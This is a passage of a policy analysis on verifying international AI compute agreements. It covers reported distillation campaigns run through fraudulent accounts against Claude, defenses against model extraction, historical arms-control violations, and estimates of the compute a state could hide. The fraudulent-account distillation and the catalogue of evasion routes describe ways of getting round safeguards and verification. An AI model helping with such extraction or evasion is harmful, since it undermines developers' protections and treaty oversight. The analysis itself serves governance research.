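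Anthropic gave the most detail. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused three Chinese developers of collecting answers from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign that had run for six weeks through almost 25,000 accounts (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). The token counts below assume 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, as Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, does in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

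| Developer accused | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses and account data. Outsiders cannot check this, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter and supports tighter export controls. But its figures are specific, and American agencies have since made similar accusations.

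On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of copying American AI models through distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies list which models each company copied and consider distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure misleading because it omits the cost of the copied data. The agencies claim only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they present no direct evidence that the government directed the campaigns.

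In November, Reuters reported that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In these documents, Beijing encourages the method to make AI cheaper for manufacturers but does not tell companies to copy American models. An earlier Reuters review found that Chinese military researchers had also used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

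China's Ministry of Commerce has publicly called the accusation baseless and a double standard, saying that American companies distill Chinese models too (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters.

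Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, is a standard technique. Anthropic calls it legitimate in itself, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The American company Thinking Machines used a Moonshot model to generate some of the early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). The dispute is over the use of false accounts and the breach of the owners' terms. A treaty would have to settle whether the copying itself is a violation, whoever does it.

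### How far distillation narrows the gap

An American official told Reuters that the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing distillation as one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Training on another model's answers has produced measurable but uneven gains. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on worked answers from three commercial models. The Llama model's score on grade-school math problems rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. On harder competition problems it rose from 1% to between 12% and 16%, but training on plain questions and answers had already brought it to 11%.

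A larger model trained on another model's answers keeps more of that model's ability. DeepSeek-R1 answers 71.5% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly. A model with 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers gets 62.1%, and one with 7 billion gets 49.1%.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tries to estimate how much compute distillation saves. For competition math alone, distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed by a factor of a hundred or more. Across a broad range of abilities, Epoch AI guesses that the reduction is several-fold and doubts that it reaches tenfold. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a few models measured in different ways.

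Lambert thinks distillation is not a crucial factor. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would have had a negligible effect on its next model, though the Moonshot and MiniMax volumes could have meaningfully improved theirs. Today's best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts, not another model's. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, similarly treats copied data mainly as a way to get a model started before reinforcement learning produces the large gains.

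The size of the gap between Chinese and American models does not show how much distillation has helped. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, and it sees little change over that period. The American agencies date the copying from late 2024. If distillation were the main reason Chinese models stay this close, the gap should have shrunk noticeably after that date. But American developers were also adding chips faster than Chinese ones, and copying may have kept the gap from growing.

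### What copying costs in compute

The formula above for training runs, 6 × parameters × tokens, also gives the compute needed to train on copied text. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of some 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. For the student model with 32 billion parameters, that comes to about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of the compute used to train R1.

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used even less. They collected answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and trained a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples. The first row of the table assumes that these examples were as long as DeepSeek's.

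| Job | FLOP | Time on 100 H100e at 35% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Train a 72-billion-parameter model on 10,750 copied examples | 2 × 10^19 | about 10 minutes |
| Distill R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model | 8 × 10^20 | 6 hours |
| Train a 72-billion-parameter model on 100 billion copied tokens | 4 × 10^22 | 2 weeks |
| Train DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 3.6 years |
| Train Grok 3 | 4 × 10^26 | 360 years |

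The copied text is cheap too. Fortune gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Fable model, so 100 billion tokens would cost $5 million, and resellers charge less.

The first three rows leave out the compute for pre-training the students, writing the teacher's answers, and any reinforcement learning. A state can avoid the pre-training by downloading a suitable model for free, and the teacher's owner supplied the compute to write the answers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a developer needs a minimum amount of compute to distill effectively. By these figures, copying itself needs very little, so most of that minimum must go to the reinforcement learning and experiments that accompany it.

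### What this does to limits on training compute

A limit on training FLOP is based on the assumption that a model's ability depends on the compute used to train it. Someone who steals a model uses no training compute, so inspectors could account for every chip-hour of training in a country and still miss a stolen frontier model running on 16 chips in an office.

Distillation weakens the assumption but doesn't remove it. The run that distilled R1 used less than a tenth of the compute that would require approval under the draft by Scher and colleagues. Training a 72-billion-parameter model on all the text that Alibaba allegedly collected would exceed the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training, but a state could stay well below that limit by training on only the best tenth of the text.

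If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of three to six across a broad range of abilities, a state that trained up to the 10^24 ceiling could end up with a model like one that took 3 to 6 × 10^24. At a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, that is worth six to nine months of progress. This loosens the limit modestly, and a verifier could allow for it by setting the ceiling lower. The saving is far larger for a narrow skill such as competition math, so a low ceiling gives much less protection against a model built for one dangerous task.

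Distillation helps much less with overtaking, because the leaders have no stronger model to copy. But Lambert points out that student models sometimes surpass their teachers, as when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude model was for a time better than its largest one.

### Rules that do not depend on training compute

An agreement could require each state to protect the weights of its strongest models to a set level, such as SL5. Some of the measures would overlap with verification, since the gateways that Cankaya and colleagues propose for detecting secret work would also make it harder to send out a terabyte unnoticed. Inspections work against this protection because they bring foreigners into the buildings where the weights are kept, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their agreement. A duty to secure weights also would not stop a government from secretly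 copying a model from a company on its own territory, or from keeping one it had promised to delete.

Limits on access to public services would slow distillation and make it easier to detect. Developers could verify their customers, share data on suspicious accounts and reserve their best models for selected users. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But blocked accounts are easy to replace, and Lambert considers distillation far harder to stop than chip exports. Strict limits also hurt lawful users. When the US Department of Commerce restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, Anthropic switched them off worldwide.

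Developers can also try to make the answers less useful for training. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine defenses on three sets of problems. Of the 27 combinations, only hiding the model's written reasoning on competition math gave substantial protection, cutting the benefit to the student model by about half. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports more encouraging results from rewriting the reasoning before the user sees it. Students trained on the altered text did worse. The American agencies recommend quietly giving weaker answers to suspected copiers. The Next Web objects that any customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it.

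Monitoring inference would catch a state that put a stolen or copied model to wide use, because that would take hundreds of thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. It would not catch a state that used a few hundred copies to do research or plan cyberattacks. It also would not stop a state from running such copies on declared chips under the name of a permitted model, unless inspectors re-ran samples of the work.

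Finally, an agreement could forbid possession of certain models, however a state obtained them. Inspectors who found the weights on a server would have proof of a violation without reconstructing any training run. To recognize a stolen model, they would have to compare its weights or its answers with the original's. A distilled model shares no weights with its teacher, so comparing weights would not identify it. Analysts have tried to infer which models learned from which by comparing the words and phrases the models overuse, but Epoch AI is unsure how reliable this evidence is.

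A ban on possessing models could only cover those that their owners had kept private. RAND sees no value in securing copies of a model that is already public, and Epoch AI finds that the best downloadable models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. If an agreement took effect now, near-frontier models would already be on disks around the world.

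## Using the record of past treaty violations

How much computing a state can do with hidden chips depends on how long they stay hidden. No government has yet had to hide chips from treaty inspectors, but several have run nuclear, biological or missile programs in breach of arms-control commitments. The table lists nine such programs that later became known.

| Program | Start | Concealment | Discovery | Lag | Progress by then |
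|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, uranium enrichment | 1982 | work at a declared research site | 1991, defector and postwar inspections | 9 years | 8 of 70 separators running |
| Iran, Natanz enrichment plant | about 2001 | unannounced, partly underground | 2002, foreign intelligence and dissidents | 1–2 years | pilot plant unfinished |
| Iran, Fordow enrichment plant | 2006 or 2007 | tunnels in a mountain | by September 2009, foreign intelligence | 2–3 years | unfinished |
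| North Korea, plutonium | 1990 or earlier | false declaration, disguised waste stores | 1992, laboratory analysis and satellite images | about 2 years | unknown, from grams to kilograms |
| North Korea, uranium enrichment | late 1990s | undeclared sites | 2002, American intelligence | about 5 years | unclear |
| Syria, reactor | about 2001 | plain outer building | 2007, Israeli intelligence | about 6 years | nearly complete |
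| Soviet Union, biological weapons | 1973 | civilian drug company | 1989, defector | 14 years from the ban | ready for mass production |
| Soviet Union, Krasnoyarsk radar | about 1979 | cover story | 1983, satellite images | about 4 years | incomplete |
| Russia, intermediate-range missile | about 2008 | tests that looked lawful | 2013, American intelligence | about 5 years | still in testing |

Most starting dates are approximate. "Discovery" here means the point at which another government or the inspectors had strong evidence, sometimes after years of suspicion. The median lag from start to discovery is about five years. In that time, a program hiding 10,000 H100e could match the compute used to train Grok 3, and even the shortest lag would be long enough for ten runs of 10^25 FLOP. The median lag was five years for the five programs that began after 1991 and six and a half for the four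 earlier ones, but nine cases are too few to show a trend.

### Iraq

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and must report their nuclear material to the IAEA. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, describe what they found there as inspectors in 1991. Iraqi officials told them that the government had turned to secret enrichment after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Scientists developed the equipment at Tuwaitha, a research center. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha to check declared nuclear material, but they did not search the other buildings.

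To enrich uranium, Iraq chose electromagnetic separation, in which magnets bend a beam of ions so that the isotope needed for bombs lands apart from the rest. The United States had used the method in the 1940s, and Western experts thought it too inefficient for anyone to use again. Most of the parts were ordinary laboratory goods. European foundries cast the large iron magnet cores in a rough shape that raised no suspicion, and Iraqi plants finished them. About 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers worked on the program.

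The main plant, at Tarmiya, had a 175-megawatt substation, enough to run Blackwell chips totaling about 145,000 H100e. During the 1991 Gulf War, analysts thought the site might be a centrifuge or missile plant. Then an American plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets, and hundreds of people rushed to remove equipment. After the war, an engineer who had fled Iraq explained what the plant was for. The engineer was one of at least three officials who fled, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. Analysts now have better images and know what an AI data center normally looks like, but they could still see a large building and misjudge its purpose, as they did at Tarmiya.

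Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb, though they were unsure that it could have made all 70 separators work. Iraq kept hiding parts of its program after it was discovered, even though inspectors now had the right to go anywhere. It denied designing a weapon until October 1991. According to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, which reproduces IAEA reports, Iraq revealed much more about its centrifuges and bomb design only after a senior general, Hussein Kamel, left the country in August 1995. Inspectors who find one hidden data center should therefore not assume that they have found them all.

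### Iran

Iran began developing centrifuges in 1985 and hid the work from the IAEA for about 17 years. A dissident group publicly revealed the Natanz plant in August 2002, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* cites analysts who think American intelligence had already told the IAEA about it. Iran clearly breached its agreement with the IAEA by importing uranium and using it in tests without reporting either. Building the plant unannounced was not clearly illegal, because the agreement then required Iran to report it only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

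Iran then accepted a rule to report new plants as soon as it decided to build them. It renounced the rule in 2007, but the IAEA considered it still binding. Iran told the IAEA about its plant at Fordow in September 2009, reportedly after learning that Western intelligence had found the site.

Inspectors later took samples at three other suspected sites and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. Their access has since shrunk. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website, Iran stopped applying the IAEA's stronger inspection rules in February 2021. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports further strikes on nuclear sites in the war that began in February 2026.

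In June 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that inspections of Iran's nuclear sites were going to happen (Euronews, *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'*, 2026). Inspections of the bombed sites had not resumed by November 19, when Murphy reported that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter (*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran calls normal inspections "materially impracticable" while attacks continue, according to Iranian state media (Press TV, *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression*, 2026), but Western governments call this stonewalling.

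Nobody outside Iran can now account for its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60% just before the 2025 strikes. That contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten of the agency's significant quantities. An AI verifier that lost track of 100,000 declared H100e for as long, 17 months, would need a new baseline and would have to allow for about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP of unrecorded work, four times the compute used to train Grok 3.

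### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its inspection agreement into force until April 1992, nearly five years late. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer 1997) describes what followed. North Korea declared less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it said came from a single round of processing in 1990. IAEA chemists found that there had been several rounds and that the plutonium did not match the waste. The United States supplied satellite images of two undeclared buildings, apparently waste stores, that North Korea had disguised with planted trees and other camouflage.

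Inspectors caught a false first declaration within months, mainly by testing the material. A list of AI chips can't be checked this way.

North Korea refused to let inspectors into the two buildings, calling them military installations. In 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct how much plutonium it had made. A cheating developer could do the same with training logs, unless the verifier already held hashes of them.

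North Korea had also promised South Korea in 1992 that it would not enrich uranium. Its plutonium plants stood idle from 1994 under the Agreed Framework, a deal with the United States, and inspectors monitored them. Meanwhile it obtained centrifuge technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. American officials accused it of secret enrichment in October 2002, and in November 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges. Monitoring the declared plants had not revealed the enrichment program.

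### The Soviet Union and Russia

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which took effect in 1975, banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons program inside Biopreparat, a civilian organization that also made medicines and vaccines and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on infected meat. The United States publicly suspected a violation by 1980, but Western governments did not understand the program's scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program in 1992.

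This case is the closest historical match for forbidden training inside permitted work. The laboratories had a lawful purpose, and their equipment looked the same whether they were making vaccines or weapons. Even after an accident killed dozens of people, people argued about its cause for ten years.

The Krasnoyarsk radar was too big to hide. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country and face outward, but the Soviet Union built this one deep in Siberia. After American satellites photographed it in 1983, the Soviet government insisted it was for tracking spacecraft. It admitted the violation in 1989.

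A Russian missile violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. According to the US Director of National Intelligence, Russia tested it at long range from a fixed launcher and at short range from a mobile one. Each kind of test could be lawful on its own, but together they allowed Russia to develop a banned missile. A state could use a similar trick by splitting a large training run into pieces that each fall below an agreement's limit.

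### What ended the secrecy

Intelligence agencies made the main discovery in six of the nine cases, defectors in two and the inspectors' own analysis in one. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reports a similar pattern for the IAEA, whose inspectors have investigated secret nuclear facilities in four countries. In three of them, they acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. In the fourth, Iraq, they had special powers after a war. An international body for chips would probably also depend on its members' spies and satellites, so the agreement should let it accept tips without revealing who supplied them.

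Iraq kept its program secret for nine years with 27,000 people involved, and the Soviet Union hid its program for longer with even more people. Both governments punished disloyalty severely, and most workers probably knew only their own part. A network of 34 small sites would need far fewer people, so MIRI's argument that dispersed training creates too many witnesses looks weak for states like these.

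The same study found no case of a state diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under the IAEA's standard safeguards. Cheating states built secret sites or did undeclared work near inspected material. If the same is true of chips, a cheating state is more likely to leave chips out of its first declaration or buy them secretly than to remove them from a site under regular inspection.

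Declarations still help, because a state that lies has to keep its story consistent. Syria bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that can shield against radiation, and told the IAEA that it was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed the suspected reactor.

### Programs that governments suspected and did not find

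The nine cases exclude secrets that nobody has uncovered, so the true typical lag may be longer. They also exclude false suspicions. In 1998 the United States suspected that North Korea was building a nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri, but American inspectors found empty tunnels there in 1999. The United States also accused the Soviet Union of exceeding a limit on the size of nuclear tests, but the two governments later resolved the concern. It was never settled whether a flash that an American satellite detected over the southern oceans in 1979 was a nuclear test.

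Iraq after 1991 is the most damaging example. Davis and Kay worried that Iraq still had an undiscovered centrifuge facility, and Iraq was hiding the site where it had developed its centrifuges. By 1998, however, the IAEA had found no sign that Iraq could still make material for a bomb, though it cautioned that "no indication" did not prove that nothing existed. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003, partly because they believed Iraq had revived its weapons programs. Kay led the search that followed, which found no revived nuclear program.

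Even ordinary doubts take a long time to settle. In 2021, 132 states had accepted the IAEA's strongest inspection rules, and the agency was still evaluating 60 of them for possible undeclared activity. Inspectors verifying an AI agreement will face many more innocent anomalies, since chips, steady power use and large cooling systems all have lawful purposes.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* gives two reasons to think that few successful nuclear programs remain secret. A bomb deters enemies only if they know about it, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. The first reason is weaker for AI, because a state that used a forbidden model to break into computers or speed up its research would gain more by keeping the model secret.

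### How the rules changed

Before 1991, the IAEA's policy was not to work with intelligence agencies, and states gave it little information about anything except declared nuclear material. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, trace how Iraq's violations changed this. In 1992 the agency began requiring states to report new facilities earlier, which its existing agreements already allowed. Wider powers required a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in May 1997. It gives inspectors access to every building at a nuclear site and lets them take samples elsewhere in the country to resolve a question.

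The protocol took six years to write, and each state was then free to accept or reject it. Only 85 states without nuclear weapons had accepted it by March 2009, and 134 by November 2022. To limit costs, negotiators also dropped some of the proposals. For example, the protocol requires reports on exports of certain nuclear equipment but not on imports, and it leaves out goods that also have non-nuclear uses.

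An AI agreement could not wait that long. If the compute needed for a given capability fell only threefold a year, it would fall about 700-fold in six years. The agreement would need to let its governing body lower thresholds and change inspection methods by vote, because new rights that every member must ratify would come too late.

States have accepted strict inspections mainly after getting used to weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors, then covered all declared facilities, and only later looked for secret ones. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for similar first steps in AI, and thinks independent researchers could soon build a shared database of public information about AI development without any government's consent. A compulsory list of the hardware in each data center looks much less feasible, because no international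 body yet has the authority to demand one.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* covers three kinds of nuclear treaty, and in each the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure. Weaker earlier systems did fail, and the IAEA's standard safeguards repeatedly missed secret facilities. The paper expresses cautious optimism that chip verification could match the strongest systems if researchers first develop secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. But it acknowledges that few states have put these systems to the test. It reports no known attempt to build a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant in a state under the Additional Protocol, so the lack of failures is little evidence that inspectors would catch one.

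The biggest difference between nuclear and AI violations is the physical evidence they leave. Enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can detect long afterwards, but a chip that trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that did not. Chips are also easier to move. Iraq needed about 100 trucks to carry its separator equipment away from inspectors, whereas the racks for 10,000 H100e would fit in half a dozen.

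The world also has far more AI chips than nuclear warheads, with more than 20 million chips and roughly 12,000 warheads. The study estimated that inspecting large data centers would cost no more than nuclear inspections, for which the IAEA had about $150 million in 2022. That estimate would not hold for a treaty that restricted groups of 16 H100e, because such a treaty could require 1.7 million chip checks a year.

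The concentration of the chip industry helps the verifier. Only a few firms design or make AI chips, whereas Iraq bought its equipment, much of which had ordinary uses, from companies in Germany, Switzerland, the United States, Japan and elsewhere. The United States and the Soviet Union also set a precedent for monitoring factories when each stationed 30 monitors outside the other's missile plants to check what left. Stationing 30 monitors at each of fewer than 20 chip factories would take under 600 people. Their job would be harder, because a chip can be carried out in a pocket, while monitors at a missile plant could ignore any vehicle too small to carry a missile.

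Finally, a hidden stock of chips falls behind if other countries keep building better ones, whereas plutonium stays usable for decades. This helps a verifier enforce a relative threshold but not an absolute one.

### Whether discovery led to enforcement

Discovery alone rarely stopped a program quickly. The IAEA can cut off technical help, demand the return of materials and report a state to the UN Security Council, but governments decide what happens next. Iraq had to give up its program because it had just been defeated in the war over Kuwait. Inspectors destroyed more than 50,000 square meters of buildings and removed all known weapon-usable material by early 1994. They left in December 1998, before new air strikes, according to IAEA text published by the Acronym Institute.

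North Korea faced much milder consequences. When the IAEA reported its violation in 1993, the Security Council only "invited" it to comply. The next year, the Agreed Framework offered it two power reactors worth about $4 billion, plus fuel oil, in exchange for freezing its plutonium plants. Inspectors would have to wait at least five years to see the suspected waste stores. Fischer thought the deal reasonable if it prevented a war and ended the weapons program. It did not end the program, and North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

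The other cases followed no common pattern. The Soviet Union began dismantling the Krasnoyarsk radar about seven years after American satellites found it, when relations had improved. The Soviet Union faced no formal penalty for its biological weapons, and Russia never opened its military laboratories to foreign visitors. Israel bombed Syria's reactor before any inspector saw it. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty, which freed Russia to keep the missile. Iran faced sanctions, agreed to a deal and was bombed in two rounds, and its uranium is still missing.

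A delayed response would do more harm with AI. The Agreed Framework came 29 months after North Korea's false declaration. In that time, 10,000 H100e could perform about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, two-thirds of the compute used to train Grok 3. Bombing a data center after the run ended would not remove a model that the state had already copied. A verifier should therefore count the detection lag plus the time governments need to respond, and the agreement should specify what members will do in the first days after a violation is discovered.

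## Adding up the routes: total hidden compute and time to assemble it

The table lists the estimates for each way of cheating. Most are for a state with China's stock at the end of 2025, about 2 million H100e. Confidence is low where a yield depends on an untested assumption.

| Route | Yield in H100e | Time to assemble | Cost | Main evidence left | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips left off the first declaration | up to 370,000 | none, the state already has them | already paid | resellers' records, informants | low |
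| Retired A100s and A800s, if the agreement does not count them | up to 100,000 | weeks | about $22,000 per H100e | Nvidia's sales records, power use | medium |
| Working chips reported as broken | about 4,500 a year per million declared | gradual | little | too many failures, missing serial numbers | medium |
| Smuggling under a working agreement | a few thousand a year, perhaps tens of thousands in the first | months to years | about $35,000 per H100e | brokers, front companies, chips that never report | low |
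| Renting abroad | several thousand per contract | months | rental fees | the cloud company's contract, payments and logs | low |
| Unreported output of a declared factory | 19,000 a year per 1,000 wafers a month | up to 8 months | little | wafer counts, test records | low |
| New secret factory | 20,000 a year while memory is scarce | 3 to 5 years | probably hundreds of millions of dollars | machine purchases, recruitment | low |
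| False chip reports | about 3,650 a year chip by chip, 340,000 with one design flaw | a year, or at once | laboratory staff and equipment | broken seals, failed inspections | low |
| Training disguised as permitted work | 20,000 per million declared, if 2% of chip time is unexplained | days | slower training | failed re-runs, power readings | low |
| Stolen or copied model | no chips, but saves most of a training run | hours to weeks | up to a few million dollars | the owner's network and account logs | medium |
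| One hidden building | houses 10,000, or with difficulty 100,000 | 6 to 12 months, or 2 to 4 years | $100 million, or $1 billion, without servers | cooling, power lines, builders | low |
| 34 small sites | houses about 540 | months | $31 million with chips | purchases, repair visits | medium |

Most of the hidden chips are ones the state owns before the agreement starts. The first two rows add up to 470,000 H100e. The routes that add chips each year without relying on a new factory or a design flaw supply about 35,000 H100e a year combined, so they would take about 13 years to match that total.

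### Why the yields do not add up

A chip is useful only if the state can run it:

usable hidden chips = the smaller of the chips obtained and the chips the state can house, power and staff

A site with 470,000 H100e would draw about 560 megawatts if it used Blackwell chips, at 1.2 kilowatts per H100e, and more if it used older chips. A single site of that size would almost certainly be discovered. The state could instead spread 100,000 H100e evenly across ten ordinary buildings, but if each had a 10% chance of discovery a year, the chance that all ten stayed hidden through the first year would be only 35%. Splitting the work across ten sites would also reduce their combined output to that of about 62,000 H100e.

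The routes also use the same chips. The 340,000 H100e that a flaw in Nvidia's Hopper chips would free from monitoring are declared chips, and so are those that might do disguised training, so the state can't use the same chip's compute for both.

One discovery can expose several routes. If smuggled, undeclared and home-made chips share a building, the technician who installs them knows about all three. If inspectors find a single smuggled chip, they know the first declaration was false, and they can trace its serial number to a broker who may have sold thousands more. A state can keep the routes separate by using different buildings and crews, but it then needs more people and loses more compute by spreading its chips out.

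Cheating at declared sites adds to the total because those chips already have power and cooling. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that extra auditing could hold the error in AI companies' reports of their own chip use to about 6%, even if the companies tried to cheat. They were not writing about a treaty, but their figure is a useful comparison for the 2% target. Two to six percent of 2 million H100e is 40,000 to 120,000 H100e.

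This route would yield nothing at first if the agreement began soon. David (in Somerville) (2026) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools for checking declared work are not ready, so a pause today would probably mean shutting data centers down. Any large site still drawing power would then be suspect.

A reasonable total for a state in China's position is 10,000 to 100,000 H100e in secret buildings, plus the 40,000 to 120,000 H100e available if declared data centers keep running. The first range is a judgment about how much compute the state could run in secret. It could own several times as many hidden chips and leave most of them in storage.

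### The AI Futures Project's model

The fullest public estimate is in a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. The scenario describes Plan A, the group's recommendation for governments. In 2029 the United States and China agree to slow AI down. They move nearly all chips into data centers that both can audit, and they make AI research public. The supplement estimates what a covert project could achieve under this agreement.

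The supplement assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's diversion and the United States' side of the plan are competently executed. It estimates that China could hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) when the deal begins without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The scenario puts the world's stock at about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029.

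The team's figures for the middle of that range differ, partly because it has revised them. Its essay *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a median of roughly 0.5%. Discussion of the scenario cites a median of 1.5 million H100e, which a team member described as the amount before accounting for detection. The branch of the story in which China cheats uses 500,000.

| Figure | Share of world compute | H100e in 2029 | The same share of today's 50 to 65 million |
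|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 0.1% | 200,000 | 50,000 to 65,000 |
| Used in the story | 0.25% | 500,000 | 125,000 to 160,000 |
| Median in the essay | 0.5% | 1 million | 250,000 to 325,000 |
| Median in the discussion | 0.75% | 1.5 million | 375,000 to 490,000 |
| High end of the interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million | 700,000 to 910,000 |

These shares are of the world's compute, and China owned only about a tenth of it at the end of 2025. If China still owned a tenth in 2029, hiding 1.5% of the world's chips would mean hiding 15% of its own. Astral Codex Ten overlooks this when it concludes that American auditors could be sure of seeing at least 98.5% of China's chips. The median of 0.5% would be 5% of China's chips, which seems plausible given how many of them were smuggled in.

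The rest of the method combines a model of AI progress with a model of secret data centers. The scenario puts the chance that a covert project both stays hidden and progresses fast enough to win at under 10%. It predicts slow progress for such a project because it treats compute as a key driver of AI progress. About half of the scenario's 200 million H100e go to AI research and development, 200 times as many as the covert project has. According to Astral Codex Ten, the result is that a hidden project would need more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the case for Plan A, likewise write that a project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

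In the scenario, an unrestrained race reaches superintelligence in 2031, so one reader asked why the covert project would need more than ten years to do what the race would have done in one. Part of the answer is that the project has so few chips that, if only compute mattered, it would need 200 years to repeat one year of the others' research. The estimate of about a decade therefore already assumes that better methods make up most of the difference, and it is sensitive to how quickly those methods improve and reach the project.

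The decade is also an estimate for overtaking, but matching the best models that existed when the deal began would be much quicker. At 35% utilization, 500,000 H100e perform about 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP a year. If the largest training runs keep their present share of the world's chips, they would reach about 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP in early 2029, which would take the project's chips four and a half years. If efficiency improved 50% a year and the project waited for better methods before starting, it could finish in about four years, including the wait. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would need about a year and a half. The model is therefore much less reassuring about a fixed capability threshold than about a relative one.

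### Leaked algorithms and other objections

Public research is the most disputed part of the plan, because researchers on a covert project can read it too. The essay estimates how much of the compliant side's progress would reach a cheat under three policies. It assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute, and that a cheat can obtain the second half only by stealing finished weights.

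| Policy | Algorithms and data that leak | Weights that leak | Total progress a cheat could use | Safety-relevant information the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training code and algorithms public | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Only selected auditors see them and report what matters for safety | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Auditors isolated, almost nothing comes out | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

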